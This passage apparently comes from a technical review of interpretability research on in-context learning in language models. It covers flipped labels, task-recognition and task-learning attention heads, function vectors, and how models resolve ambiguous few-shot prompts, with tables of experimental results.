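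The benefit was smaller on entailment than on sentiment. This fits Si and colleagues' finding that identifying examples helped little when the model had trouble detecting the feature that determined the label.

*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that recognising a familiar task and learning the mapping compete while a model trains, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

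### Flipped labels

Flipped labels are a harder test because the examples contradict what the label words normally mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per label and scored the answers against the original labels. A model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would score 0%. When every label was flipped, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell no further than about chance.

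Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the meaning of labels emerges with size, but their results suggest that training matters too. With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM, never fell below chance. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the eight-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the same-sized PaLM by 9.6 points. Instruction tuning had made the model better at using arbitrary labels but worse at overriding meaningful ones.

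On one entailment dataset with "foo" and "bar" labels, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than chance, while the 540-billion-parameter version did well.

More recent small models adopt flipped labels gradually. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using prompts that named the task. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one flipped example lowered accuracy on sentiment classification by 5 to 10 points. With eight examples, its accuracy on a set of film reviews was 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones.

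When the example labels were flipped, 52.6% of the model's answers followed them, so the model was split almost evenly between the examples and its prior knowledge. Krishna Kumar argues that such models can't override label meanings, because none of the answers was both correct and consistent with the flipped examples. But no answer can be both when the labels are flipped. More examples don't necessarily settle the conflict. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually learned flipped labels less well than ordinary ones, even with as many examples as the test allowed.

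Examples can nevertheless override a written definition. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped the definitions of categories in political texts but kept the category names. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions in 10.8% of cases and the original categories in 55.8%. Changing the examples' labels redirected its answers, and it followed the new definitions much more often when the examples matched them. *When Specifications Conflict* found the opposite for mathematical functions, where models followed definitions over examples.

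### What counts as learning

A model can follow the pairs without finding a rule. Mishra and colleagues also chose examples that resembled each test input, which greatly improved accuracy on two of their three datasets. They then gave each text the most common label among its nearest examples, without using a language model, and this much simpler method recovered 74 to 93% of the improvement. A model could therefore gain much of the benefit by copying labels from similar texts.

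A symbol test may also involve more recognition than it seems to. A model that answers "foo" for a good review might have learned a new category, or it might have recognised sentiment and learned only that "foo" stands for "positive". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition.

The verb prompt also mixes recognition and learning. The pair "make: made" doesn't show that the past tense of "swim" is "swam", so the model must already know how to form the past tense. But it can use the pair to choose between two tasks it knows, copying and forming the past tense. The Bayesian account allows for this, but Pan and colleagues' definition of recognition does not, because it excludes information about which input goes with which output.

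### What recognition can settle in an ambiguous prompt

If two possible tasks have the same kinds of inputs and outputs in the same format, a model can't tell them apart by recognition alone. In AmbiBench, the sentences and the labels X and Y look the same whether the subject or the location decides the label, so only the pairing of sentences with labels reveals the rule. By contrast, a list of people followed by sports suggests the task of naming each person's sport, even if the pairs are wrong.

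The five ambiguous tasks of Wang, Wang and colleagues fall between these cases. Whether a model recognises a familiar task or learns the mapping depends on how finely it distinguishes types of output.

| Intended task | Rival reading | Broad type of output | Clue in an identifying output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | Copy | English verb for both | "made" is a past form |
| Traditional Chinese | Copy | Chinese character for both | 衛 is not a Simplified character |
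| Capitalisation | Copy | English word for both | "Indigo" has a capital letter |
| French translation | Copy | French or English word | "soldat" is not an English word |
| Japanese translation | Translate into Chinese | Japanese or Chinese word | 玉ねぎ contains Japanese syllabic characters |

In the two translation tasks, the readings call for different languages, so a model may need only to recognise the language of the outputs. In the other three tasks, a model that identifies only the category "English verb" or "Chinese character" cannot choose between the readings. A model that uses finer details can still choose without using which input is paired with which output. For example, "made" appears among the outputs of the verb prompt but not among the inputs, which rules out copying.

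Shuffling the outputs would help to separate these explanations. The prompt "let: made; put: let; make: put; swim:" keeps the original inputs and outputs but pairs them incorrectly. If a model still answered "swam", it would probably be relying on recognition. A model that compared each input with its own output would no longer have evidence for the past tense.

None of this helps with an underspecified prompt, where the model has to fall back on its default preference.

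### Separate attention heads

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads responsible for task recognition and for task learning. Their method uses the vector that a model has for scoring each possible next token. A token's score is high when the model's final activations point in the same direction as its vector. The vectors for a task's labels, such as "positive" and "negative", span a subspace.

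If a head's output at the last position is a, its two scores are

recognition score = ‖projection of a onto the label subspace‖

learning score = average over wrong labels of a · (u_correct − u_wrong) / recognition score

The recognition score measures how much of the head's output concerns the labels. The learning score measures how much that part favours the correct label over the others. A head that raised "positive" and "negative" equally could have a high recognition score, but its learning score would be zero.

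The researchers applied this to six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They used seven classification datasets and eight examples per prompt, and selected the top 3% of heads on each score. They then removed the selected heads from Llama 3 8B:

- Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the task's labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed.
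- Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10 points, but accuracy fell by about 30. The model still gave valid labels but often chose the wrong one.

The team also scrambled the letters of the input texts in the examples, which left no usable mapping, and removing the learning heads made almost no difference. When they flipped the labels instead, removing the heads raised accuracy measured against the original labels. This suggests that the heads were pushing the model towards the mapping in the prompt, not simply towards the usual meaning of the labels.

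Yang and colleagues also added the heads' average outputs to the activations for prompts without examples, much as Todd and colleagues did with function vectors. On classification, the recognition heads' outputs raised accuracy to about the few-shot level in Llama 3 8B, while the learning heads' outputs helped less. In the two Qwen models, both sets of outputs worked about equally well. When the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment, the learning heads' outputs helped more in most models. That task has no short list of valid answers, so promoting a few label words helps less.

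"Recognition" has a narrower meaning here than in Pan and colleagues' work, because the score measures only whether a head promotes the label words. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the learning heads were in layer 17 on average and the recognition heads in layer 26. Under this narrower meaning, the order means that the model began to favour the correct label over the wrong one before it had raised either above the rest of its vocabulary, not that it learned the mapping before it identified the task.

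The method doesn't carry over easily to the verb prompt, which has no fixed set of labels. Yang and colleagues did not test ambiguous prompts, and a head that promotes both "swim" and "swam" would not help the model choose between them. Their learning heads attended mostly to the test input rather than to the examples, so it is unclear how those heads obtain the mapping.

*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) drew a similar distinction by copying activations from one prompt to another in nine models. The type of task transferred every time, but the particular pairing of inputs and outputs transferred in only 62% of cases. The two also depended on different parts of the network.

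### Where a model stores an arbitrary mapping

Gao and Gao traced how a mapping gets from the examples to the answer in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. When a label such as "foo" follows a sentence, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the sentence's class, such as "complaint", into the activations at the label's position, which then hold both the label and its class. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers attend to labels whose stored class matches the class of the test sentence, and copy them.

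To test this, Gao and Gao replaced the sentence in one example with a sentence of the other class and kept its label. In Qwen3-4B, this cut the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by a factor of about 18. Changing only the attention keys at the label positions in the upper layers reproduced about 80% of the effect, measured in log odds. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect, so the effect came from the change of class rather than the change of wording.

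When the labels were words that described the classes, the same types of heads carried the influence of the examples, but the influence of the words' ordinary meaning came from elsewhere in the network. A model given flipped labels therefore has two competing sources for its answer. Gao and Gao also found heads that work against the most recent label in the prompt. In a series of models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the more these heads suppressed the labels' ordinary meaning, the better the model followed flipped labels.

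These experiments used sentences with one relevant class, such as sentiment or topic. In an underspecified prompt, a sentence has two classes that predict its label equally well. A positive film review labelled "foo" could lead the heads to store "positive", "film" or both, and the model's label for a positive restaurant review would depend on which of these the heads matched.

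## How examples inform one another before the model decides

A model could interpret each example in a prompt separately and combine the results at the end, a step that Bakalova and colleagues call aggregation. Before combining them, it could also let earlier examples change how it represents later ones, which they call contextualisation. They found both steps in Gemma-2 2B, and contextualisation mattered most when many of the examples were ambiguous.

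### Cutting the links between positions

Bakalova and colleagues treated a prompt as a series of positions: the input and output of each example, the test input, and the separators (a tab between input and output, and a line break between examples). A link runs from one position to a later one that can attend to it.

To cut a link, they replaced the keys and values that the later position reads from the earlier one, in every layer and attention head at once. The replacements came from a corrupted prompt with the same separators and number of tokens, but with random words such as "misreference" instead of the real inputs and outputs. Other positions could still read the original keys and values.

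The team then cut every link except a chosen few and tested the model. If it still does well, the remaining links are enough for the task. This test is more demanding than cutting a few links and watching accuracy fall, which shows only that those links play some part.

The experiments used five tasks that the model could already do well: copying a word, capitalising it, giving a verb's past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. Each task had 100 test inputs, and most of the experiments used prompts with 3 or 10 examples.

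### One prompt, two steps

In the prompt "Moldova: Chisinau; Georgia: Tbilisi; Tanzania: Dodoma; Germany:", the position of each output takes in information from its own input, so the position of "Tbilisi" also holds information about "Georgia".

Contextualisation happens in the lower half of the network. The position of "Georgia" takes in information from "Moldova", and the position of "Tbilisi" from "Chisinau". This could help the model interpret "Georgia" in the second example as the country rather than the American state, whose capital is Atlanta.

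Aggregation happens mostly in the middle and upper layers. The last position, the separator after "Germany", gathers information from the three outputs and from "Germany", and the model answers "Berlin".

Most of the attention heads that produce the function vector take part in aggregation. For each task, Bakalova and colleagues identified the ten heads that contribute most to the vector. In the capitals task, all ten are in layers 12 to 17. The past-tense and copying tasks share six of their ten heads, so much of the difference between them must lie in the information the heads carry.

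### Where aggregation is enough

The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 3, 5 and 10 examples. "Aggregation only" keeps just the links from each example's input to its output, and the links from those outputs and the test input to the last position. The last column adds links between examples.

| Task | Full model | Aggregation only | With contextualisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100 / 93 / 100 | 91 / 92 / 96 | not needed |
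| Past tense | 96 / 93 / 99 | 84 / 70 / 93 | 93 / 75 / 94 |
| Athlete to sport | 86 / 83 / 91 | 83 / 68 / 80 | 83 / 76 / 87 |
| Capitalisation | 97 / 80 / 99 | 53 / 31 / 55 | 89 / 74 / 97 |
| Country to capital | 90 / 85 / 88 | 40 / 36 / 41 | 79 / 66 / 80 |

With ten examples, aggregation alone came close to the full model's accuracy on copying, the past tense and sports, but reached less than 60% of it on capitalisation and capital cities. Links between neighbouring examples made up most of the difference for capital cities. Capitalisation needed links from each output to all later outputs.

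Accuracy was lower with five examples than with three in almost every case, even in the full model. On capitalisation, the full model's accuracy fell from 97% to 80%, a drop too large to be chance with 100 test inputs. But it was back at 98% with seven examples, so the cause may be the particular prompts rather than the number of examples.

The same sets of links recovered at least 90% of the full accuracy in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, again with ten examples. On the capitals task, aggregation alone worked much better in these larger models than in the small one (78% and 80%, against 41%). On the capitalisation task it worked worse (16% and 34%, against 55%), so larger models still need contextualisation for some tasks.

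A separate experiment suggests that extra layers can partly make up for missing links. Bakalova and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to predict a number from 20 others, using a rule that the examples in each prompt shared. Networks with few layers did much worse when they had only the aggregation links. Adding links between the outputs removed all or nearly all of this difference.

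In long prompts, an example may need information from only a fraction of the others. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 on prompts containing 500 labelled examples of bank customers' questions, divided into blocks of 50. When each example could attend only to its own block, the previous block and the first block, the model kept 94% of the performance it had with full attention. The test included no deliberate ambiguity, so it doesn't show how far back a model must attend to resolve an ambiguity.

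### What the links carry

Bakalova and colleagues tested what information a link carries by using replacements that kept some properties of the original prompt and changed others. When the links from the outputs to the last position carried information from different but correct examples, such as Panama and its capital, the model did as well as before. These links therefore carry the task, not the particular words.

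The model failed when the replacements paired countries with the wrong capitals, as in "France: London". Each pair was still a country and a capital, so the links must carry the relation between the two words. The copying, capitalisation and past-tense tasks gave the same result.

The sports task was the exception. The model kept more than 90% of its accuracy even when the links carried the wrong sport for each athlete, as long as the inputs were athletes and the outputs were sports. The model can infer this task from the types alone, which helps explain why random labels sometimes reduce accuracy only slightly.

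The links between examples mainly carry information about the type of input. In the capitals task with three examples, accuracy fell from 79% to 58% when the test input's position had received information from random words instead of the earlier countries. Substituting other countries did not lower accuracy. The test input's representation thus includes information about what type of inputs came before it.

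On a capitalisation task with three examples, replacing the earlier outputs with random words lowered accuracy from 89% to 56%, but replacing them with other capitalised words lowered it only to 81%. The 8-point loss with capitalised words suggests that the links between examples also carry some information about the task itself.

### Whether the test input selects the examples

Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. If aggregation worked this way, the last position would attend most to examples whose inputs resemble the test input. The prediction for "Germany" might then depend more on "Austria: Vienna" than on "Tanzania: Dodoma".

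Bakalova and colleagues tested whether the specific words in the test input affect which examples the model uses. They replaced the queries or the keys on the links to the last position with those from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy changed by at most four percentage points with either 3 or 10 examples, so the specific words had almost no effect. But every example in these prompts identified the task about equally well, so the test could not show whether more informative examples have more influence.

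The test input matters much more when the labels are arbitrary. Gao and Gao found that the most selective heads in Qwen3-4B gave 60 to 80% of their attention to labels from examples in the same class as the test sentence. The two results are compatible because a label such as "foo" has to come from the prompt, so the model must find an example of the right class. "Berlin" appears nowhere in the capitals prompt, so the examples can only show the model what to do with "Germany".

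Examples also inform one another in prompts with arbitrary labels. Gao and Gao found early heads that attend from each label to previous copies of it. Later layers use these repeats as a sign that the prompt contains a pattern to follow. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class and 96% of the time with six. The model could use even a label that appeared only once if other labels repeated, so the signal applies to the prompt as a whole.

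### Copying and other fallbacks

When Bakalova and colleagues cut off information about the task, the model's errors followed a pattern. Most of the errors they could interpret were of three kinds:

- copying the test input
- giving a wrong answer of the right type, such as another country's capital
- copying some other word from the prompt

The kind of error depended on what information was left. If the links to the last position carried only random words, the model often copied. The separators were still in place, so it could probably detect the prompt's repeated structure but not identify the task. If the links carried the right types but the wrong pairs, the model often gave a wrong answer of the right type.

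Other researchers have found copying errors in different tasks. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024), models had to count the vowels in a word. A typical error was answering "1" or "2" for "Florida" because those numbers appeared in the examples. Smaller models made many such errors. The paper traced the errors to a small set of neurons, and removing those neurons improved the models' internal representation of the task.

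Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a task in which copying and following a rule give different answers. Each prompt defines made-up word endings for "small", "big", "one" and "many" and combines them, as in "big one zud = zud-or-um". For "big many wug", the rule gives "wug-or-nak", but copying the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six clearly favored the copied answer, eight the correct one, and three were in between. Model size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule.

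Yang and colleagues also trained a small model not to attend to the ending it was copying. The model still could not produce the correct form, so copying was not what had prevented it from doing so. Gemma-2 2B, however, can form the past tense when the examples are clear, so if it copies in a mixed prompt, it has probably misjudged the task.

### Seven ambiguous verbs out of ten

Bakalova and colleagues chose 20 verbs that have the same form in the present and the past, and put some of them at random positions in the past-tense prompts to make copying a plausible reading of the task. In one 10-shot prompt, only the first, sixth and ninth verbs ("extend", "last" and "reflect") distinguished the past-tense task from copying.

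The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column keeps all the links except those involving separators before the last position.

| Examples | Ambiguous | Full model | Aggregation only | Plus links between neighbours | All links except separators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 96 | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| 3 | 1 | 98 | 66 | 73 | 81 |
| 3 | 2 | 66 | 34 | 41 | 47 |
| 10 | 0 | 99 | 93 | 94 | 92 |
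| 10 | 3 | 98 | 95 | 98 | 98 |
| 10 | 5 | 98 | 80 | 93 | 98 |
| 10 | 7 | 95 | 56 | 68 | 85 |

When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, the full model was still right 95% of the time. Aggregation alone was right 56% of the time, down from 93% when none of the examples were ambiguous. Most of the wrong answers were copies of the test input.

The hardest 3-shot prompts had one identifying example and two ambiguous ones, and the full model scored 66% on them. It scored 95% on the hardest 10-shot prompts, which had three identifying examples and seven ambiguous ones, although the share of ambiguous examples was nearly the same. The longer prompts add two identifying examples and five ambiguous ones, so the odds calculation from the Bayesian account predicts an improvement if one identifying example outweighs two and a half ambiguous ones.

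In principle, aggregation alone could do that calculation, with the last position adding up the evidence that each example supplies on its own. In practice, without contextualisation, "reflect: reflected" seems to count for too little against a series of pairs like "set: set". Aggregation alone handles both ordinary past-tense prompts and ordinary copying prompts, but it has difficulty when the last position receives evidence for both tasks.

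Links between neighbouring inputs and between neighbouring outputs raised accuracy from 56% to 68%. With about 100 test prompts, chance could explain some of that gain, but not the gap between 56% and 95%. The separators also mattered here, although removing them had done little harm on most ordinary prompts with ten examples. Accuracy reached 89.9% with a fuller set of links, which connected each output to all later outputs and included the separators.

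### Reinterpreted or strengthened examples

Contextualisation could resolve the ambiguity in two ways. The model might reinterpret the ambiguous examples, so that after "extend: extended" it represents "set: set" as a past tense instead of a copy. Or it might strengthen the identifying examples, so that after several pairs like "set: set" its representation of "reflect: reflected" can better override them.

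Bakalova and colleagues tested these hypotheses by replacing the information the last position receives from one group of examples. The replacements came from prompts whose examples were either all ambiguous or all identifying. The test used 10-shot prompts with seven ambiguous examples and kept only the fuller set of links, which gave 90% accuracy before any replacement.

| Examples replaced | Prompt supplying the replacements | Accuracy |
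|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90% |
| Ambiguous | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Ambiguous | All identifying | 94% |
| Identifying | All ambiguous | 2% |
| Identifying | All identifying | 46% |

The second row is evidence against reinterpretation. When every example in a prompt is ambiguous, no earlier pair can show that "set: set" is a past tense. Yet representations from such prompts worked just as well as the originals. So even if the original representations of ambiguous examples contained information from the identifying ones, the model could choose the task without it.

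The last row is the main evidence for strengthening. The replacement representations came from correct past-tense examples that identify the task, but the model had processed those examples without any ambiguous ones nearby. Accuracy fell by almost half. Swapping in material from another prompt is unlikely to be the cause by itself, because similar swaps between ordinary prompts for the same task did not lower accuracy. An identifying example therefore seems to work much better when its representation reflects the ambiguous examples before it.

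The drop to 2% in the fourth row is less useful for choosing between the hypotheses, because replacing the identifying examples with ambiguous ones removes nearly all the evidence for the past tense and makes copying the natural answer. The drop does confirm that the ambiguous examples could not supply that evidence themselves.

Because attention runs only backwards, the order of the examples should matter. The model can use earlier ambiguous examples to strengthen an identifying example near the end of the prompt, but not one at the very start. Bakalova and colleagues placed the examples at random and did not compare accuracy by position, so their results do not test this prediction.

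The evidence for strengthening comes from one task in one model, Gemma-2 2B. The larger Gemma-2 models were tested only on ordinary prompts. In the verb task, the model could also distinguish the two kinds of example just by comparing strings, which the Japanese translation task would rule out.

The substitution test also changed keys and values together, so it can't show whether a strengthened example draws more attention or supplies better information. Wang and colleagues later changed the two separately to find out which matters more.

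## How attention picks out the informative examples at 3, 5 and 10 shots

Contextualisation could make an identifying example draw more attention or supply better information. Wang and colleagues tested these two effects separately and found that the change in attention usually matters more.

They tested six open models: Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion. Each model did five ordinary tasks and the five ambiguous ones, whose mixed prompts came in two arrangements. The prompts had 3, 5 or 10 examples. Most of the detailed figures come from Gemma-2 2B.

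The measurements concern the attention heads that produce the function vector. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads by disabling each kind in 12 models. Few-shot performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models.

### A function vector for each prompt

Earlier work averaged a function vector over many prompts, which hides what any one mixture of examples contributes. Wang and colleagues instead compute a vector for a single prompt p:

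v(p) = Σ a(p), summed over the function-vector heads

Here a(p) is a head's output at the last position. To find the heads, the team shuffled the example outputs in some prompts so that the pairs no longer showed the task. In these prompts, they replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In Gemma-2 2B, they kept the 20 of 208 heads with the largest effect.

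To test a vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last position of a prompt with no examples, only a test input and a separator:

h → h + α · v(p)

The number α sets the strength. Injection accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model then answers correctly. The team tried a range of strengths and layers and kept the best result, which inflates the scores somewhat, though this applied to every condition. Injection accuracy can also differ from accuracy on the full prompt, where the model may use information that doesn't pass through these heads.

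A single vector can't represent every task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that such a vector works like one example distilled from those in the prompt. The paper predicts that the vector will fail on "high-rank" mappings, roughly those that need several independent pieces of information, and confirms this in language models. The limit should matter less for tasks like the past tense, where the model has already learned the mapping and only has to select it.

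### Adding up the examples

The function vector of a prompt is close to a weighted sum of vectors from its individual examples. An attention head's output is also a weighted sum, but that doesn't guarantee this result, because the softmax sets all the weights together. Removing one example changes the attention to every other one, so contributions measured one at a time need not add up to the full vector.

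Wang and colleagues obtained a vector vᵢ for each example by letting the last position attend only to that example and the test input. They then looked for the weights that best fit

v(p) ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + ... + wₙvₙ

with one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma-2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the real vector was at least 0.925, where 1 means that they point the same way. The sum also accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation in the real vectors.

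Part of this agreement comes from the task alone. When the team used example vectors from other prompts for the same task, the cosine similarity was often still 0.80 to 0.85. Wang and colleagues report in their conference slides that the reconstructed vectors recovered at least 97% of the real vectors' injection accuracy. Recovery was lower in a small check on mixed tense prompts with 20 examples, at 88% in Gemma-2 2B and 82% in the 9B model.

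The attention weights show which examples dominate. To see how contextualisation affects these weights, the team compared the intact model with an isolated version. In the isolated version, the examples can't attend to each other and the test input can't attend to the examples, but the last position can still attend to everything. The table gives the weights for 5-shot tense prompts, in which the second and fourth examples identify the task.

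| Version | 1 (ambiguous) | 2 (identifying) | 3 (ambiguous) | 4 (identifying) | 5 (ambiguous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Intact | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The identifying examples' weights add up to 0.52 in the isolated version and 0.89 in the intact version. All five weights total about 1.14 and 1.16 respectively, so the identifying examples' share is 46% in the isolated version and 77% in the intact version. The last example has the largest weight in the isolated version and almost no weight in the intact version.

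Position explains some of this shift, because contextualisation also gave more weight to the second example in ordinary tasks, where every example identifies the task. The next table shows the combined share of the second and fourth examples in both kinds of prompt. The shares are approximate because a few weights are slightly negative.

| Task | Prompt | Isolated | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | Mixed | 46% | 77% |
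| Traditional Chinese | Mixed | 56% | 73% |
| Japanese translation | Mixed | 46% | 69% |
| French translation | Mixed | 57% | 69% |
| Capitalisation | Mixed | 53% | 92% |
| Past tense | Ordinary | 36% | 49% |
| French translation | Ordinary | 39% | 45% |
| Country to capital | Ordinary | 40% | 48% |
| Person to sport | Ordinary | 37% | 51% |

On the past-tense task, the share rose by 31 points in mixed prompts and 13 points in ordinary ones, so a little over half of the rise in mixed prompts seems to depend on ambiguity. On the French task, the rises were about 13 and 5 points.

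### Identifying examples attract attention on their own

Even in the isolated version, the function-vector heads gave identifying examples more attention. Attention peaked at these examples in mixed prompts, whereas in ordinary tasks it mostly depended on position, with later examples getting more.

The slides by Wang and colleagues include attention values for comparing all six models at 5 shots. The table shows how much of the attention to examples went to the second and fourth. These two examples identify the task in the Chinese prompts, but in the capitals prompts they are no more informative than the rest.

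| Model (isolated version) | Capitals, ordinary | Chinese characters, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 39% | 52% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 36% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 53% |

The preference was weakest in Gemma-2 27B, where the first example, an ambiguous one, got slightly more attention than either identifying example.

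Wang and colleagues identified the source of the preference by keeping the query at the last position fixed and changing only the keys of some examples. In one version, they gave the ambiguous examples keys from identifying examples in other prompts for the same task. In the other, they gave the identifying examples keys from ambiguous ones. Each replacement had the same number of tokens as the original, so nothing in the prompt changed position.

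After either swap, all the examples had the same kind of key, and attention largely followed position again, so the keys cause the preference. Since the examples in this version can't exchange information, each key must mark its example as identifying or ambiguous before the model compares it with the others.

In the four copying tasks, the mark could simply be that the output differs from the input, and in the Japanese task it could reflect the hiragana in 玉ねぎ. The test therefore does not show whether the keys distinguish the two kinds of example by form or by meaning.

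### What contextualisation does at each length

On ordinary tasks, contextualisation reduces the preference for recent examples, mainly in longer prompts. Wang and colleagues measured this with the centre of attention, C = Σ i · pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of example attention that goes to example i. A higher C means that attention falls later in the prompt. The table gives C for the isolated version of Gemma-2 2B, then for the intact model.

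| Ordinary task | 3 shots | 5 shots | 10 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even attention | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.50 |
| Country to capital | 2.18 → 2.16 | 3.28 → 3.08 | 5.98 → 5.44 |
| Person to sport | 2.03 → 2.12 | 3.13 → 3.07 | 6.05 → 5.39 |
| Park to country | 2.05 → 2.11 | 3.10 → 3.12 | 5.89 → 5.58 |
| Past tense | 2.10 → 2.20 | 3.21 → 3.15 | 5.99 → 5.47 |
| French translation | 2.09 → 2.21 | 3.19 → 3.30 | 6.04 → 5.91 |

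With three examples, the centre moved slightly later in four of the five tasks. With five, the changes were small and mixed. With ten, it moved earlier in every task, by an average of 0.43 positions, though French hardly changed.

When a task is ambiguous, contextualisation concentrates attention on the examples that identify it. The next table, based on the slides, shows the attention weights for 10-shot tense prompts in which the third, sixth and ninth examples identify the task.

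| Example | Isolated | Intact |
|---|---|---|
| Third (identifying) | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Sixth (identifying) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Ninth (identifying) | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Average of the seven ambiguous examples | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The three identifying examples received 32% of the heads' attention in the isolated version and 61% in the intact model. Excluding attention to the test input and other tokens outside the examples, their share rose from about 37% to 64%. The average identifying example got about 1.4 times as much attention as the average ambiguous one in the isolated version, and about four times as much in the intact model.

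The earliest identifying example gained the most attention weight. Its weight tripled, although only two ambiguous examples came before it, while the weight of the ninth rose by about a quarter. One might expect the ninth to gain more if ambiguous examples strengthened whatever followed them, but the general shift towards earlier examples in 10-shot prompts may have outweighed any such effect.

### Is selection sharper in short prompts?

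To compare lengths, Wang and colleagues used normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly attention is spread over the n examples:

Ĥ = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

It equals 1 when every example gets the same attention and 0 when one example gets all the attention. The table again gives results for Gemma-2 2B, first isolated and then intact, averaged over the two arrangements.

| Ambiguous task | 3 shots | 5 shots | 10 shots |
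|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.971 → 0.848 | 0.980 → 0.893 | 0.983 → 0.881 |
| Traditional Chinese | 0.976 → 0.815 | 0.974 → 0.877 | 0.978 → 0.899 |
| Japanese translation | 0.991 → 0.940 | 0.992 → 0.967 | 0.992 → 0.976 |
| French translation | 0.961 → 0.824 | 0.966 → 0.889 | 0.983 → 0.917 |
| Capitalisation | 0.996 → 0.855 | 0.992 → 0.901 | 0.986 → 0.910 |
| Average drop | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

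The paper's text gives an average drop of 0.08 to 0.15, which doesn't quite match these figures. The drops look small because entropy changes slowly when attention is nearly even. In the 10-shot tense prompts, an entropy drop of about 0.10 corresponds to the rise from 37% to 64%.

By this measure, selection is sharpest at 3 shots. But the measure divides by log n, so the same change in entropy gives a smaller value in a longer prompt. Without that division, the average drop in entropy is largest at 10 shots, at 0.23 bits, compared with 0.19 at 3 shots and 0.18 at 5.

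The number of identifying examples also matters, and it rises from one in a 3-shot prompt to three in a 10-shot prompt. If a model divided its attention evenly among them and ignored the rest, Ĥ would be 0 at 3 shots, 0.43 at 5 and 0.48 at 10. Contextualisation moved average Ĥ about 13% of the way to that value at every length, so the figures don't show that the model selects more strongly in short prompts.

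Entropy also doesn't measure which examples gain attention. On ordinary 3-shot prompts, it fell by about 0.02 on average even though no example was more informative than another. The Japanese task had the smallest drops, and it is the only one in which comparing the input with the output reveals nothing. This suggests that an obvious surface difference makes selection easier. But meaning or script must play some part, because the identifying examples' share of the function vector also rose substantially in the Japanese task.

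Other work suggests that the components for inferring a task are already active in short prompts. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel traced a circuit for applying abstract rules in three families of models. The circuit was already detectable and working before the models became accurate, and the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold between 1 and 10 shots. Copying activations between prompts of different lengths raised accuracy on 1-shot prompts from 17% to 88%. The prompts did not require the models to choose between rival readings of the task, but the results fit the idea that extra examples mostly strengthen a process that has already begun.

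### Attention or content

Contextualisation could improve the function vector by changing how much attention each example gets (routing) or by changing the information each example passes on (content). To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues took the queries and keys from either the isolated or the intact model, independently chose which of the two supplied the values, and measured injection accuracy for all four combinations.

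Let F(r, c) be the injection accuracy, where r is 1 if the queries and keys come from the intact model and 0 if they come from the isolated version, and c does the same for the values. The contribution of routing is

routing = ½[F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)] + ½[F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)]

This is the average of two gains from changing the routing, one measured with isolated values and the other with contextualised values. The formula for content is the same with routing and content swapped, and the two contributions add up to the total gain, F(1, 1) − F(0, 0).

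Six models, five ambiguous tasks, three prompt lengths and two arrangements gave 180 settings. The team counted a contribution if it raised injection accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. The table shows how many of each model's 30 settings met that threshold.

| Model | Routing | Content | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 25 | 13 | 4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 28 | 22 | 0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 27 | 3 | 3 |
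| Llama 3.2 1B | 19 | 9 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 1 | 6 |
| All six | 146 | 56 | 31 |

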